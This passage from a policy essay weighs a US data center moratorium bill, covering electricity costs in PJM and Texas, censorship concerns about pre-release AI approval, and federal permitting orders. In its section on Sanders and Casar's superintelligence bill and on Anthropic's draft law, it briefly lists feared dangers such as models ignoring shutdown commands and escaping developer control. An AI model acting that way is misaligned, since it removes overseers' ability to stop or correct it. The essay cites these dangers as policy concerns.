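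The record may be a poor guide to the next few years. Watten and colleagues warn that limits on new supply could reverse their result. C3 News Mag's *Blocking Data Centers Won’t Make Electricity Cheaper*, which opposes the bill, accepts that growth lowers prices only where supply can respond. The pattern may already be changing. Prices in Virginia and Texas, two of the states with the most data centers, had been falling, adjusted for inflation, but rose in 2025, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues.

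### The mid-Atlantic's capacity auctions

The best evidence for the sponsors comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in the District of Columbia and all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions, normally three years in advance, to pay power plants to be available in a given year. It buys capacity based on its forecast of demand, and customers pay for that capacity through their bills.

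PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day in the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 the following year, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026). Follett cites this almost tenfold jump to show that data centers can't get enough power, but doesn't mention that households pay for it. In July 2026 the price reached the legal cap of $325. A household that uses 3 kilowatts at the summer peak would account for roughly $32 of capacity costs a year at $28.92 and $356 at $325.

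Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, calculates what each auction would have cost without data centers. Its head, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in the July auction, or 38 percent. Over the last four auctions, the figure was $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of the total. The $6.3 billion comes to about $95 for each of the region's 66 million people, although businesses pay much of it. PJM (2026) points out that customers don't pay the whole $16.4 billion at auction prices, because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts.

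Capacity is only one part of the wholesale bill. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) reported in August that the region's total wholesale costs so far that year had risen 46 percent to $56.7 billion. Data centers accounted for 9 percent of that total, or about $5 billion. That amount is too large to be consistent with Energy Secretary Chris Wright's statement, in OPB's *As electricity costs rise* (2026), that "Americans are not paying higher prices because of data centers."

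It is less clear how much PJM itself is to blame. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide what to buy. They concluded that errors in the model had cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and that the auction's design was the main reason bills had risen by about 20 percent. Depp cites an estimate that growth in peak demand, mainly from data centers, explains about half of the increase in capacity costs. These explanations are compatible, because a badly designed auction can turn a moderate increase in demand into a very large increase in price.

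Data centers that don't exist yet accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in costs that the monitor attributed to data centers for the December 2025 auction, according to Utility Dive. Some of them may never open. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 megawatts of capacity, which could now be as small as 630 megawatts after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers. In the earlier example, if the grid spent $300 million a year preparing for a data center that never opened, the remaining customers would pay 13 cents per kWh.

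In July, PJM failed to buy enough capacity to meet its reliability standard, even at 11 times the 2024 price. Free-market writers are right that high prices should attract new power plants, but the price cap is partly to blame for the shortfall because it keeps prices below the level that might bring in more supply. New Jersey state investigators also say investors are reluctant to build because they can't tell how much data center demand will appear or how PJM will change its rules. Faster permits and fewer lawsuits would not raise the cap or reduce this uncertainty.

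### If Texas builds everything

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of all 371 data centers that companies have announced in Texas, which would draw 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. Watten and colleagues studied 2015 to 2024, when the whole country added only 21.3 gigawatts, so both results could be right.

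The model finds the cheapest combination of new power plants and transmission lines that would serve the data centers, then calculates wholesale prices and what households would pay for the lines. With 2023's weather, household power would cost 1.64 cents more per kWh from May to October, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh. Other years' weather gave results between 1.28 and 2.26 cents. Higher wholesale prices caused 68 percent of the increase and transmission charges the rest.

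These are forecasts, and companies will probably cancel some of the projects. But wholesale prices would rise by 0.67 cents even if they built only a quarter of the total, compared with 1.12 cents for all of it.

The results support part of the free-market remedy. When the researchers let companies build gas plants beside the data centers, the increase fell from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. But those plants would be connected to the public grid, unlike the ones Fisher proposes. If companies could build gas plants only at existing sites, serving the data centers would cost $4.5 billion a year with new transmission lines and $16.7 billion without them. Even in the best of these cases, household costs would rise.

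### Tariffs, a ban and the bill's own rule

Many states now set separate electricity rates, or tariffs, for large customers, which are meant to cover the cost of serving them. In 2024 ratepayers in seven PJM states paid $4.3 billion for transmission projects that connected data centers, according to an analysis that Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite. A good tariff would charge the data centers' owners for those projects instead.

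It would also have to replace the secret contracts that some utilities offer to attract technology companies. If the data center in the example adds only $100 million in costs but has negotiated a price of 4 cents per kWh, it pays $80 million and everyone else's rate rises to 10.2 cents. At the ordinary rate, it would have lowered everyone else's rate.

Tariffs for wires and substations do little about wholesale prices, which cause most of the increase in the Texas model. Bowring goes further and wants data centers in PJM to contract for their own new power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. He says that without a separate auction, technology companies can't keep their pledge to protect consumers from the cost of the power their data centers use. Like Fisher's plan, his would make data centers find their own supply, but it would keep them connected to the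 grid so they could still share its fixed costs.

A national moratorium would probably hold down bills in PJM for a while, since it would remove most unbuilt data centers from demand forecasts. Free-market writers rarely acknowledge this. But PJM has already held auctions that set charges until May 2029, and customers would still owe most of those charges. Where the grid has spare capacity, a ban would deny ratepayers the savings that new data centers could bring. And because the moratorium has no end date, investors would find it even harder to judge whether a new power plant would be profitable, so prices could jump when data center construction resumed.

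PJM could get much of the same relief without stopping construction anywhere. Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*, reported on 19 November that state ratepayer advocates and Bowring's firm have asked PJM to delay its December auction until it takes data centers out of the forecast.

The moratorium bill would also require that data centers built after the ban not raise consumers' utility bills. Free-market writers could accept the principle, since Fisher promises the same thing, but the wording is a problem. A single data center may raise wholesale prices by too little to measure, while hundreds of them together raise bills noticeably, so testing each site separately could let all of them through. A strict reading could instead block a data center that pays all its own costs but raises the wholesale price by a hundredth of a cent.

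Congress could instead require data centers to pay for the new capacity and power lines they need, and to add new supply to the grid before drawing power from it. An off-grid data center with its own gas plant might satisfy the moratorium bill's rule on utility bills, but it would probably violate the rule against worsening climate change.

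## The Dossier: pre-release approval as censorship

Most free-market critics of the moratorium bill object to the halt in construction, but The Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'*, an essay from April 2026, focuses more on one of the laws that would end the halt. The Dossier is a Substack newsletter by Jordan Schachtel, a conservative journalist in Washington who has also written for the Federalist, according to Improve the News' *Jordan Schachtel*. The essay appeared shortly before Sanders held a panel on AI at the Capitol on 29 April, and its subtitle calls the moratorium campaign a "Trojan Horse for Political Censorship."

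The Dossier argues that the construction ban gets the attention but is only a "cudgel," and that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez really want pre-release approval. No company could offer a model, or even a new feature, until a federal office approved it. The bill does not define "safe and effective" or limit what counts as a threat to "the future of humanity," so officials could interpret those words as they liked. They could block a model that gave unwelcome answers about climate change or elections by never approving it, without having to ban it. The bill's export controls would then push other countries into the same system, which The Dossier compares to China's.

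### Leverage for what?

The ban is leverage, but it is harder to show that pre-release approval is the sponsors' main aim. Sharing AI's profits with workers and protecting ratepayers have the same legal weight in the bill. The Dossier attributes climate groups' sudden interest in data centers to the approval clause, but the complaints about power, pollution and water in their December letter are reason enough for environmental groups to oppose the centers.

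Sanders's later plans are better evidence for the essay. On 3 September he and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. The announcement from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a cabinet-level AI agency with a process for reviewing models, and a pause in advanced development until the agency has written its rules. People who evaded the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

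So Sanders does want federal officials to decide which models companies may build. But the dangers he and Casar describe are models that hack into other companies, ignore shutdown commands, help someone make a bioweapon, or could overthrow a government. The announcement contains nothing about a model's views on climate or elections.

### A law that Congress has not written

The Dossier quotes the approval clause accurately but treats it as if it would take effect with the rest of the bill. If Congress passed the moratorium, OpenAI could still release a new model without seeking approval. The Senate text leaves federal review to a later law, which would have to name the agency, define an AI product and describe the test, and opponents could fight each of those choices.

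The moratorium would put thousands of builders out of work and leave the industry desperate to resume construction, so Congress might accept a badly drafted review law to get the ban lifted. The clause has no lower limit, so a law that followed it closely could cover a spell checker as well as the most powerful models. The cost of approval would then fall hardest on small developers. The Dossier suspects that this is why large companies such as Anthropic get along with groups that want a pause.

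A threat to "privacy and civil rights" is the harm in the clause that comes closest to letting officials judge the content of a model's answers. An agency could use it to stop a hiring tool from rejecting applicants because of their race, which would be an ordinary use of discrimination law. The agency could also refuse to approve a chatbot because it considered the chatbot's answers about religion or immigration bigoted, which would be a judgment about opinions.

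### A phrase from drug law

The essay traces "safe and effective" to the "covid playbook." Health officials repeated the phrase constantly about the vaccines, but they took it from the legal standard for medicines. In 1937 a poisonous syrup killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad, Congress also required evidence that drugs worked.

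Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says the phrase describes a way to stop AI executives from releasing harmful products. Drug approval is an awkward model for this. A company asks the Food and Drug Administration to approve a drug for a particular condition, and a trial can measure whether patients with that condition improve. A chatbot has no single purpose, since the same model may write a poem, check a contract and find a flaw in a bank's software.

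An agency could test whether a model helps people make a pathogen, but it has no obvious way to test whether the model is "effective" at everything. If it tried, it would have to decide which answers are correct. That would be harmless for arithmetic, but for questions about vaccines or election fraud it would give officials much of the power that The Dossier warns about.

### How courts treat licenses to speak

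A prior restraint is a government order or rule that blocks speech before it happens. England required a license to print books until 1695, and American courts have treated anything similar with suspicion. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court threw out an order that had shut down a scandal-mongering Minneapolis newspaper. In 1971, it refused to let the Nixon administration block publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Court presumes that prior restraints are unconstitutional and requires the government to prove otherwise, but it has never ruled them out completely. In *Near*, it suggested that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships.

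Courts can strike down a licensing law because its standard is too vague. Lakewood, Ohio, gave its mayor almost unlimited discretion over permits for newspaper racks on public sidewalks. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court let a newspaper challenge the ordinance without first applying for a permit. The Court reasoned that a publisher who depends on an official's goodwill may censor itself to keep it.

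Slow or one-sided procedures can also make a licensing law unconstitutional. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors and wait for approval before showing it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court held that a censor must promptly either issue the license or go to court and prove that the film is not protected speech.

A federal office that could reject a chatbot for threatening "the health and well-being of working families" would probably fail the *Lakewood* test if a court decided that it was licensing speech. *Freedman* dealt with nearly the same tactic the essay describes, in which officials suppress something by indefinitely delaying its approval. The Dossier does not mention these cases, which support its complaint about the vague wording but also make its prediction less likely.

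### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. The best-known ruling came in May 2025, in a case Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, wrote that she was not prepared to call them speech at that stage of the case, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

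Judges have been more willing to protect speech when a person uses AI to say something. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election material after the maker of a Kamala Harris parody sued. A company might also claim that it expresses itself by training a chatbot to answer in a certain way. The Supreme Court said in 2024 that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to show, although Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the same would hold if a company left those choices to an AI.

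Older disputes about software are a better guide to licensing the models themselves. In the 1990s the federal government required a license to export encryption code, and it treated posting code online as exporting it. An appeals court panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that the requirement was a prior restraint on a mathematician who wanted to publish his work. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

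By that reasoning, a court might well accept a carefully written law that tests whether models can break into computer networks. Tests of whether models help people make bioweapons are a harder case, since instructions for making a virus are also words, but the government has few stronger interests than preventing such weapons. A law that tested answers about climate policy would almost certainly fail. But lawsuits take years, and a company with a model awaiting approval might find it cheaper to change the model's answers than to sue.

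### Approval as an export

The essay's claim about other countries follows from the bill's text, since the rules a country would need to match under section 4 include government approval before release. Few democracies have a similar requirement. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most capable models assess and document the models' risks, but developers don't need a regulator's permission to release them. To keep buying chips, Germany or Japan would have to regulate releases more strictly than it does now.

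China is closer. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer public chatbots must keep their output in line with "core socialist values," and those whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Section 4 does not define "comparable," so a Secretary of Commerce could in principle decide that China's system met the approval condition. The reference to civil rights ought to prevent this, but a clause intended to keep AI safe should not leave doubt about whether Chinese censorship satisfies it.

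### Pressure without a license

The Dossier treats political control of AI as a project of the left, but President Trump has also made rules that affect models' output. In July 2025 he signed an order against "woke AI," requiring federal agencies to buy only truth-seeking, ideologically neutral language models. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts models' answers. The order applies only to purchases, and a government has more freedom in what it buys than in what it lets private citizens read. But a company that sells the same model to everyone may adjust it for all its users to keep a federal contract.

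In the summer of 2026, the administration also imposed export controls that shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models, after a rapid series of phone calls between officials and the company's executives. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the shutdown, citing Politico, and adds that some in the industry now worry about losing access to their technology on an official's whim. The shutdown, which took place under existing law, is close to what the essay warns about.

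### Narrower ways to review a model

Officials in Washington became much more interested in reviewing models soon after the essay appeared. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" afterwards in what the administration said and did about AI risk. Around the beginning of June, Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, 2026). The Commerce Department runs the reviews, and by October it had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*).

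The companies can decline. An AI safety accord that several of them signed with Trump has no penalties or timeline, and the task force he created to coordinate AI policy has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

The main proposal in Congress for binding rules is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) introduced in July. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described their June draft as relying on private audits of finished models, with no federal license. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for the auditors and let the government stop the deployment of risky models.

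Anthropic wrote a much narrower draft, which Politico published on 16 October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

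The government would carry the burden of proof, a judge would decide, and an unpopular opinion would not be grounds for blocking a release. The Supreme Court required nearly the same safeguards of Maryland's film censors. These safeguards are also hard to reconcile with the theory that Anthropic wants a federal licensing office to keep out its competitors.

| | What the reviewers would look for | Who could stop a model |
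|---|---|---|
| Moratorium bill's approval condition | Safety, effectiveness and threats to working families, privacy, civil rights and humanity | The federal government, with no agency named |
| Sanders and Casar's plan | Superintelligence and dangerous capabilities | A new cabinet-level agency |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | The federal government |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent mass harm of three kinds | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
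| Trump's current reviews | Mainly cybersecurity risk | Nobody, since companies take part voluntarily |

Only the moratorium bill's condition gives officials an obvious way to fault a model for its politics. The bill's sponsors could have largely prevented this by limiting review to a list of physical dangers and adding a sentence that forbade judging a model by its viewpoint.

A short list also has drawbacks, as safety advocates complained when they read Anthropic's draft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what makes a model safe, so Congress would have to pass a new law whenever a new danger appeared. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted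 that the draft doesn't tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some of what the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

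An agency with broad discretion can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw, but it can also abuse that discretion. The Dossier considers only the danger of a partisan regulator. How much discretion to allow depends partly on whether a voter fears that more than a rogue model.

### Effective altruists and Humans First

Much of the essay is about who supports the moratorium. It says the bill depends on a well-funded network of activists, many aligned with effective altruism. Effective altruists try to use evidence to work out how to do the most good, and many regard AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity.

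Its main example is Humans First, a group that campaigns against the power of AI companies. In March, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* had already called the group a "censorship vehicle" built by the effective altruist left to win over conservatives. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, shared that essay in a post with more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk called it "troubling," according to NBC News Clone's *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, a reworked copy of an NBC News report.

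The March essay's history is largely accurate. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that two people from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, incorporated Humans First in January 2026, and that the center gave the group a loan it has not yet repaid. The article also reports that by early 2024 the center had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the connection.

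Schachtel infers from this history that the group's conservatives are a front, which they deny. Joe Allen, who helped start the group and is a colleague of the broadcaster Steve Bannon, said he had "not been head-hunted and stooged." The Center for AI Safety wrote that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better. Amy Kremer, the Trump supporter who became chair of Humans First in April, told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the group had taken no money from Moskovitz and that he had not given to the center for several years. She refused to tell Transformer how large the loan was.

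Kremer is also an odd choice to front a campaign for censorship. When she took over, she accused the big technology companies of having "silenced anyone who questioned the COVID narrative," much the same complaint that The Dossier makes about the government. In May, Humans First published a letter in which more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including Bannon, asked him to examine and approve the most powerful new models before their release. They evidently did not expect Trump to use this power to silence conservatives, but a later president would inherit it.

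The Dossier linked Humans First to the moratorium bill when the connection was weak. The idea for a moratorium came from Food & Water Watch, and Humans First was then mainly asking politicians to refuse money from AI companies. Humans First turned to data centers later, holding protests over the summer and planning a bus tour for September. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, accused it of using a leftist network to organize those protests (Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*).

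AI safety groups spend money on persuasion, including videos by social media influencers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But the movement looks too divided to be following one plan. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* explains that local campaigners often focus on water, which some safety advocates think is a greatly exaggerated problem, while other opponents of AI dismiss talk of human extinction as industry hype.

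Transformer identifies Schachtel as a policy advisor to Innovation Council Action, a group that promotes Trump's AI agenda and announced plans to spend $100 million on the midterms. The group does not have to name its donors, according to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*. Hashim (2026) found in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* that two of its three directors are executives at Craft Ventures, Sacks's venture capital firm. Craft said that it was not a donor or involved, and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. These connections do not show that anyone paid for Schachtel's essay, just as the loan to Humans First does not show that anyone dictated Kremer's views.

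### Grants to journalists

Schachtel has also criticized the Tarbell Center, which gives grants and fellowships to journalists who cover AI. In *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, he calculated from the center's own list that it pays an average of more than $7,600 per article and as much as $20,000 for one. Alexander Muse, a conservative writer, repeats the figures in *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, published by Amuse on X, and adds that most of Tarbell's money comes from Coefficient Giving.

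Muse argues that Tarbell doesn't need to tell reporters what to write, because a funder can choose applicants who already agree with it. That is a reasonable worry about any foundation that pays for journalism, including free-market ones. But an average payment per article isn't evidence of what the articles said. A researcher could test the theory by comparing the work of grant winners with that of rejected applicants, or with the winners' earlier reporting.

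Muse's test is much weaker. He applied for a Tarbell grant and wrote, before receiving an answer, that a refusal would show that Tarbell was buying a viewpoint. But Tarbell could turn him down for other reasons, such as a thin proposal or too many applicants. Muse also does not report asking the center for its side.

### Sanders's Capitol panel

The Dossier also cited the guest list for Sanders's 29 April panel to support its argument. Two of the four speakers were Chinese: Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University. The others were Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal.

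The essay is right that the Chinese speakers have official roles. Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Zeng sits on a similar body under the science ministry, according to the essay. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, accused Sanders of giving China "a seat at the table" on American AI policy, according to Political Bytes' *Sanders' Capitol Hill AI Panel With Chinese Officials Draws Bipartisan Criticism* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Fox News report.

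The essay goes much further when it calls these speakers part of the coalition "driving the legislation." Sanders had introduced his bill five weeks before the panel, which was about international cooperation and the risk of human extinction. Zeng and Xue took part by video from China.

Xue's answers in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, include no call for America to stop building. He rejected the idea that the two countries are in a race and proposed that they work together on safety standards and emergency protocols. When Sanders asked how China regulates AI, Xue mentioned its chatbot rules but not the political content they require, which a less friendly questioner might have asked about.

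The critics have some reason to be wary of the advice that there is no race, because China would gain if Americans accepted it while China kept building. Sanders answered that Trump himself was about to discuss AI with Xi Jinping. According to Responsible Statecraft, Sanders said he was "surprised and delighted" to find AI safety on their agenda.

The essay also describes Tegmark as wanting to shut down AI indefinitely and surrender American sovereignty to a global government. His Future of Life Institute published the 2023 pause letter, and in 2025 it organized a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. That prohibition could last a very long time, but it would not apply to today's chatbots. Tegmark's influence also extends beyond the left. In March, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to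 work with the institute on training crisis counselors and collecting reports of harm from AI companions.

### Talk of a foreign plot

Other opponents of the moratorium claim that foreigners are directing the resistance to data centers. Kevin O'Leary, an investor on the television show *Shark Tank*, blamed "nefarious" foreign actors for opposition to the 40,000-acre data center he wants to build in Utah. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum agreed and called the foreign-directed activity an attack. Demand Progress' *Stop dangerous billionaire-funded AI data centers!*, a petition for the moratorium bill that cites The Washington Post, dismisses this as a conspiracy theory. The group points to a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their area.

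Muse has tried to supply evidence of foreign propaganda, which a poll can't rule out. In Amuse on X's *Follow the Money*, he lists grants from foreign billionaires to groups that oppose data centers. The foundation of Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire who has long lived in the United States, gave $1,255,000 in 2024 to the education fund of Americans for Financial Reform. That group then signed the December 2025 letter calling for a national moratorium, and Sanders introduced his bill 107 days later.

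Tax filings can confirm the grant, and the dates are correct, but everything else is inference. Wyss's foundation gave the money the year before the letter. The recipient works mainly on banks and Wall Street and was one of the letter's more than 230 signatories. A senator who already supports an idea can have a five-page bill drafted in much less than the 107 days that Muse finds suspiciously fast.

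Muse's evidence about China concerns a different donor, Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who moved to Shanghai. According to a New York Times investigation that Muse cites, Singham has financed left-wing groups, including Code Pink, that repeat Chinese government positions. Muse does not trace any of Singham's money to the moratorium letter or the bill. To connect data centers with foreign funding, he cites a Bitcoin Policy Institute report that again uses the Wyss grant as evidence. The institute promotes bitcoin, and the bill would cover large bitcoin mines with liquid cooling.

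According to the same report, Chinese state media warn Americans about what data centers will do to their power grid, while Beijing subsidizes electricity for its own data centers. The warnings may well be propaganda, but New Jersey households would notice their higher electricity bills without them. Muse concedes that this part of his case rests on "motive plus mechanism" and says he can't know whether the people involved intend to help China.

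He has better evidence of coordination among Americans than of a foreign plot. A Food & Water Watch employee told Wired that New York's moratorium bill was "our idea," and an ally described a working group covering several states. Organizers in Republican counties also admitted leaving climate change out of their pitch. Advocacy groups of every kind draft bills and adjust their message to the audience, though conservatives may resent it. Proving a foreign plot would require evidence that a foreign government paid or instructed the people organizing against data centers. Congressional committees are investigating Singham's network and could still find such evidence.

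## The Trump administration: building AI infrastructure fast

President Trump had already spent eight months trying to speed up data center construction when Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop it. He had told federal agencies to shorten environmental reviews and offer government land, and three weeks before the announcement he hosted seven technology companies as they promised to pay for their own power. Most of this program has less legal force than the bill would have, because a president can direct federal agencies but can't repeal state laws or make a county approve a building.

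| Date | Measure | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Recommends steps to federal agencies |
| July 2025 | Executive Order 14318 | Directs agencies to speed up permits and offer land and money |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Directs officials to fight state AI laws but cannot cancel them |
| March 2026 | Ratepayer Protection Pledge | None, since the companies' promises are voluntary |
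| March 2026 | National AI legislative framework | Asks Congress to pass laws |

### The plan and the permitting order

The White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race," on 23 July 2025. The plan treats AI as a matter of national competitiveness, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, and makes more than 90 recommendations. For data centers, it calls for faster permits, the use of federal land and a halt to early power plant closures. The Energy Department had already begun keeping old plants open. In May 2025, about a week before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the department ordered it to keep running.

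Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on the day the plan came out. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, five times the threshold in the moratorium bill's hardware test. It can also cover the power lines, chip factories and gas, coal, nuclear or geothermal plants that data centers depend on. Its list of power plants doesn't mention wind or solar, although wind, solar and batteries make up most of the generating capacity that developers are adding this year.

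Much of the order concerns environmental reviews. A full study under the National Environmental Policy Act can take years. Agencies may skip it for "categorical exclusions," actions that normally do little harm, and Trump told them to find or create exclusions that would help data centers. He also told them to presume that a federal loan or grant doesn't trigger a review if federal money covers less than half of a project's cost.

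Wildlife officials usually check projects one at a time for harm to endangered species. Under the order, once the government has picked federal sites for data centers, a single consultation will cover ten years of common construction work. The Environmental Protection Agency must rewrite air, water and toxic waste rules to speed up permits, and it must look for polluted industrial land that data centers could reuse. The government can also post large projects on a public website with a schedule for their reviews, so people can easily see when an agency is late.

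These instructions weaken Robert Mayo's argument that data centers already face plenty of regulation. Ten months before Mayo made it, Trump had ordered agencies to make all three federal environmental laws on Mayo's list less of an obstacle.

Free-market writers should also dislike section 3 of the order, which directs the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements for qualifying projects. Reason and Depp are closer to Sanders than to Trump on subsidies.

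The day after Trump signed the order, the Energy Department named four of its properties as data center sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. It had earlier set a goal of having data centers running on its land by the end of 2027. In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers added data centers to a standing permit for commercial buildings that fill no more than half an acre of wetland or stream. President Biden had also ordered government land offered for data centers, in January 2025, but he wanted builders to bring clean power with them. Trump revoked that order.

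### Waiting for the grid

Faster federal permits do little for a company that builds on private farmland, because it may not need a major federal permit. It is more likely to be waiting for a county's approval or for a grid connection, which Follett says can take five years. Order 14318 doesn't change the terms on which utilities connect customers.

The administration has also tried to influence those terms through the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power lines. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the commission to consider national rules for connecting customers that draw more than 20 megawatts. States had mostly handled these connections, and some state regulators objected.

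On 16 January 2026, Wright and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum announced an agreement with governors of both parties, which the Department of the Interior's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* calls "landmark". They urged PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, to hold an emergency auction for new power plants and charge technology companies for them. The Dallas Express wrote that the intervention was expected to produce the largest development of power plants in American history. PJM may buy less than a tenth of the capacity it first planned, because utilities have lowered their forecasts. The smaller purchase would be good for ratepayers if the new forecasts are right, but it would be a small result compared with what was expected.

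### State AI laws and local zoning

The administration has had more difficulty with preemption, in which a federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Supporters then tried to add a similar rule to the annual defense bill, but that also failed after opposition from both parties, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

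On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Under the order, states with laws that the administration considered too burdensome could also lose some federal broadband money. But only Congress or a court can set a state law aside, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have both survived. Trump also used the order to direct two of his advisers to draft a law for Congress, as Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* explains.

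The White House released its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 20 March 2026, five days before the moratorium bill appeared. The framework is a list of requests to Congress rather than a bill. In it, the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to stop states from regulating AI development. The White House also opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI, which would rule out a new agency to run the pre-release approval that Sanders wants. To prevent censorship, it asks Congress to stop federal officials from pressing AI companies to change content for partisan reasons.

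The administration wants to preempt state laws while its allies accuse Sanders of taking choices away from communities. This is less hypocritical than it first appears, because the framework makes an exception for "state zoning laws" and for states' authority over where AI infrastructure goes. A county could still reject a data center, but its state could no longer make the company that trains models there test them for dangers. The Cato Institute proposes almost the same division, with Washington regulating AI products and local governments regulating data centers.

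It is unclear whether the exception would cover New York's pause, which holds up environmental permits but doesn't change zoning. The framework would also protect laws "of general applicability," such as a noise limit for all buildings, but a permit freeze that applies only to data centers isn't one. New York could argue that its order isn't an AI law because it concerns water and electricity. If Congress copied the framework's wording into a statute, a court would probably have to decide.

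Sanders could also use the White House's argument for preemption to defend a national rule on data center construction. In its framework, the White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy and national security. A data center in Virginia also serves customers across the country, and the administration itself says that building more data centers is vital to national security.

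Congress has not passed the framework. EDUCAUSE's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) warned that there was "no guarantee" Congress would act soon, especially in an election year, and expected child safety to move faster than preemption. Republicans also had no single plan, since Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had proposed her own sweeping AI bill.

### The pledge to pay for power

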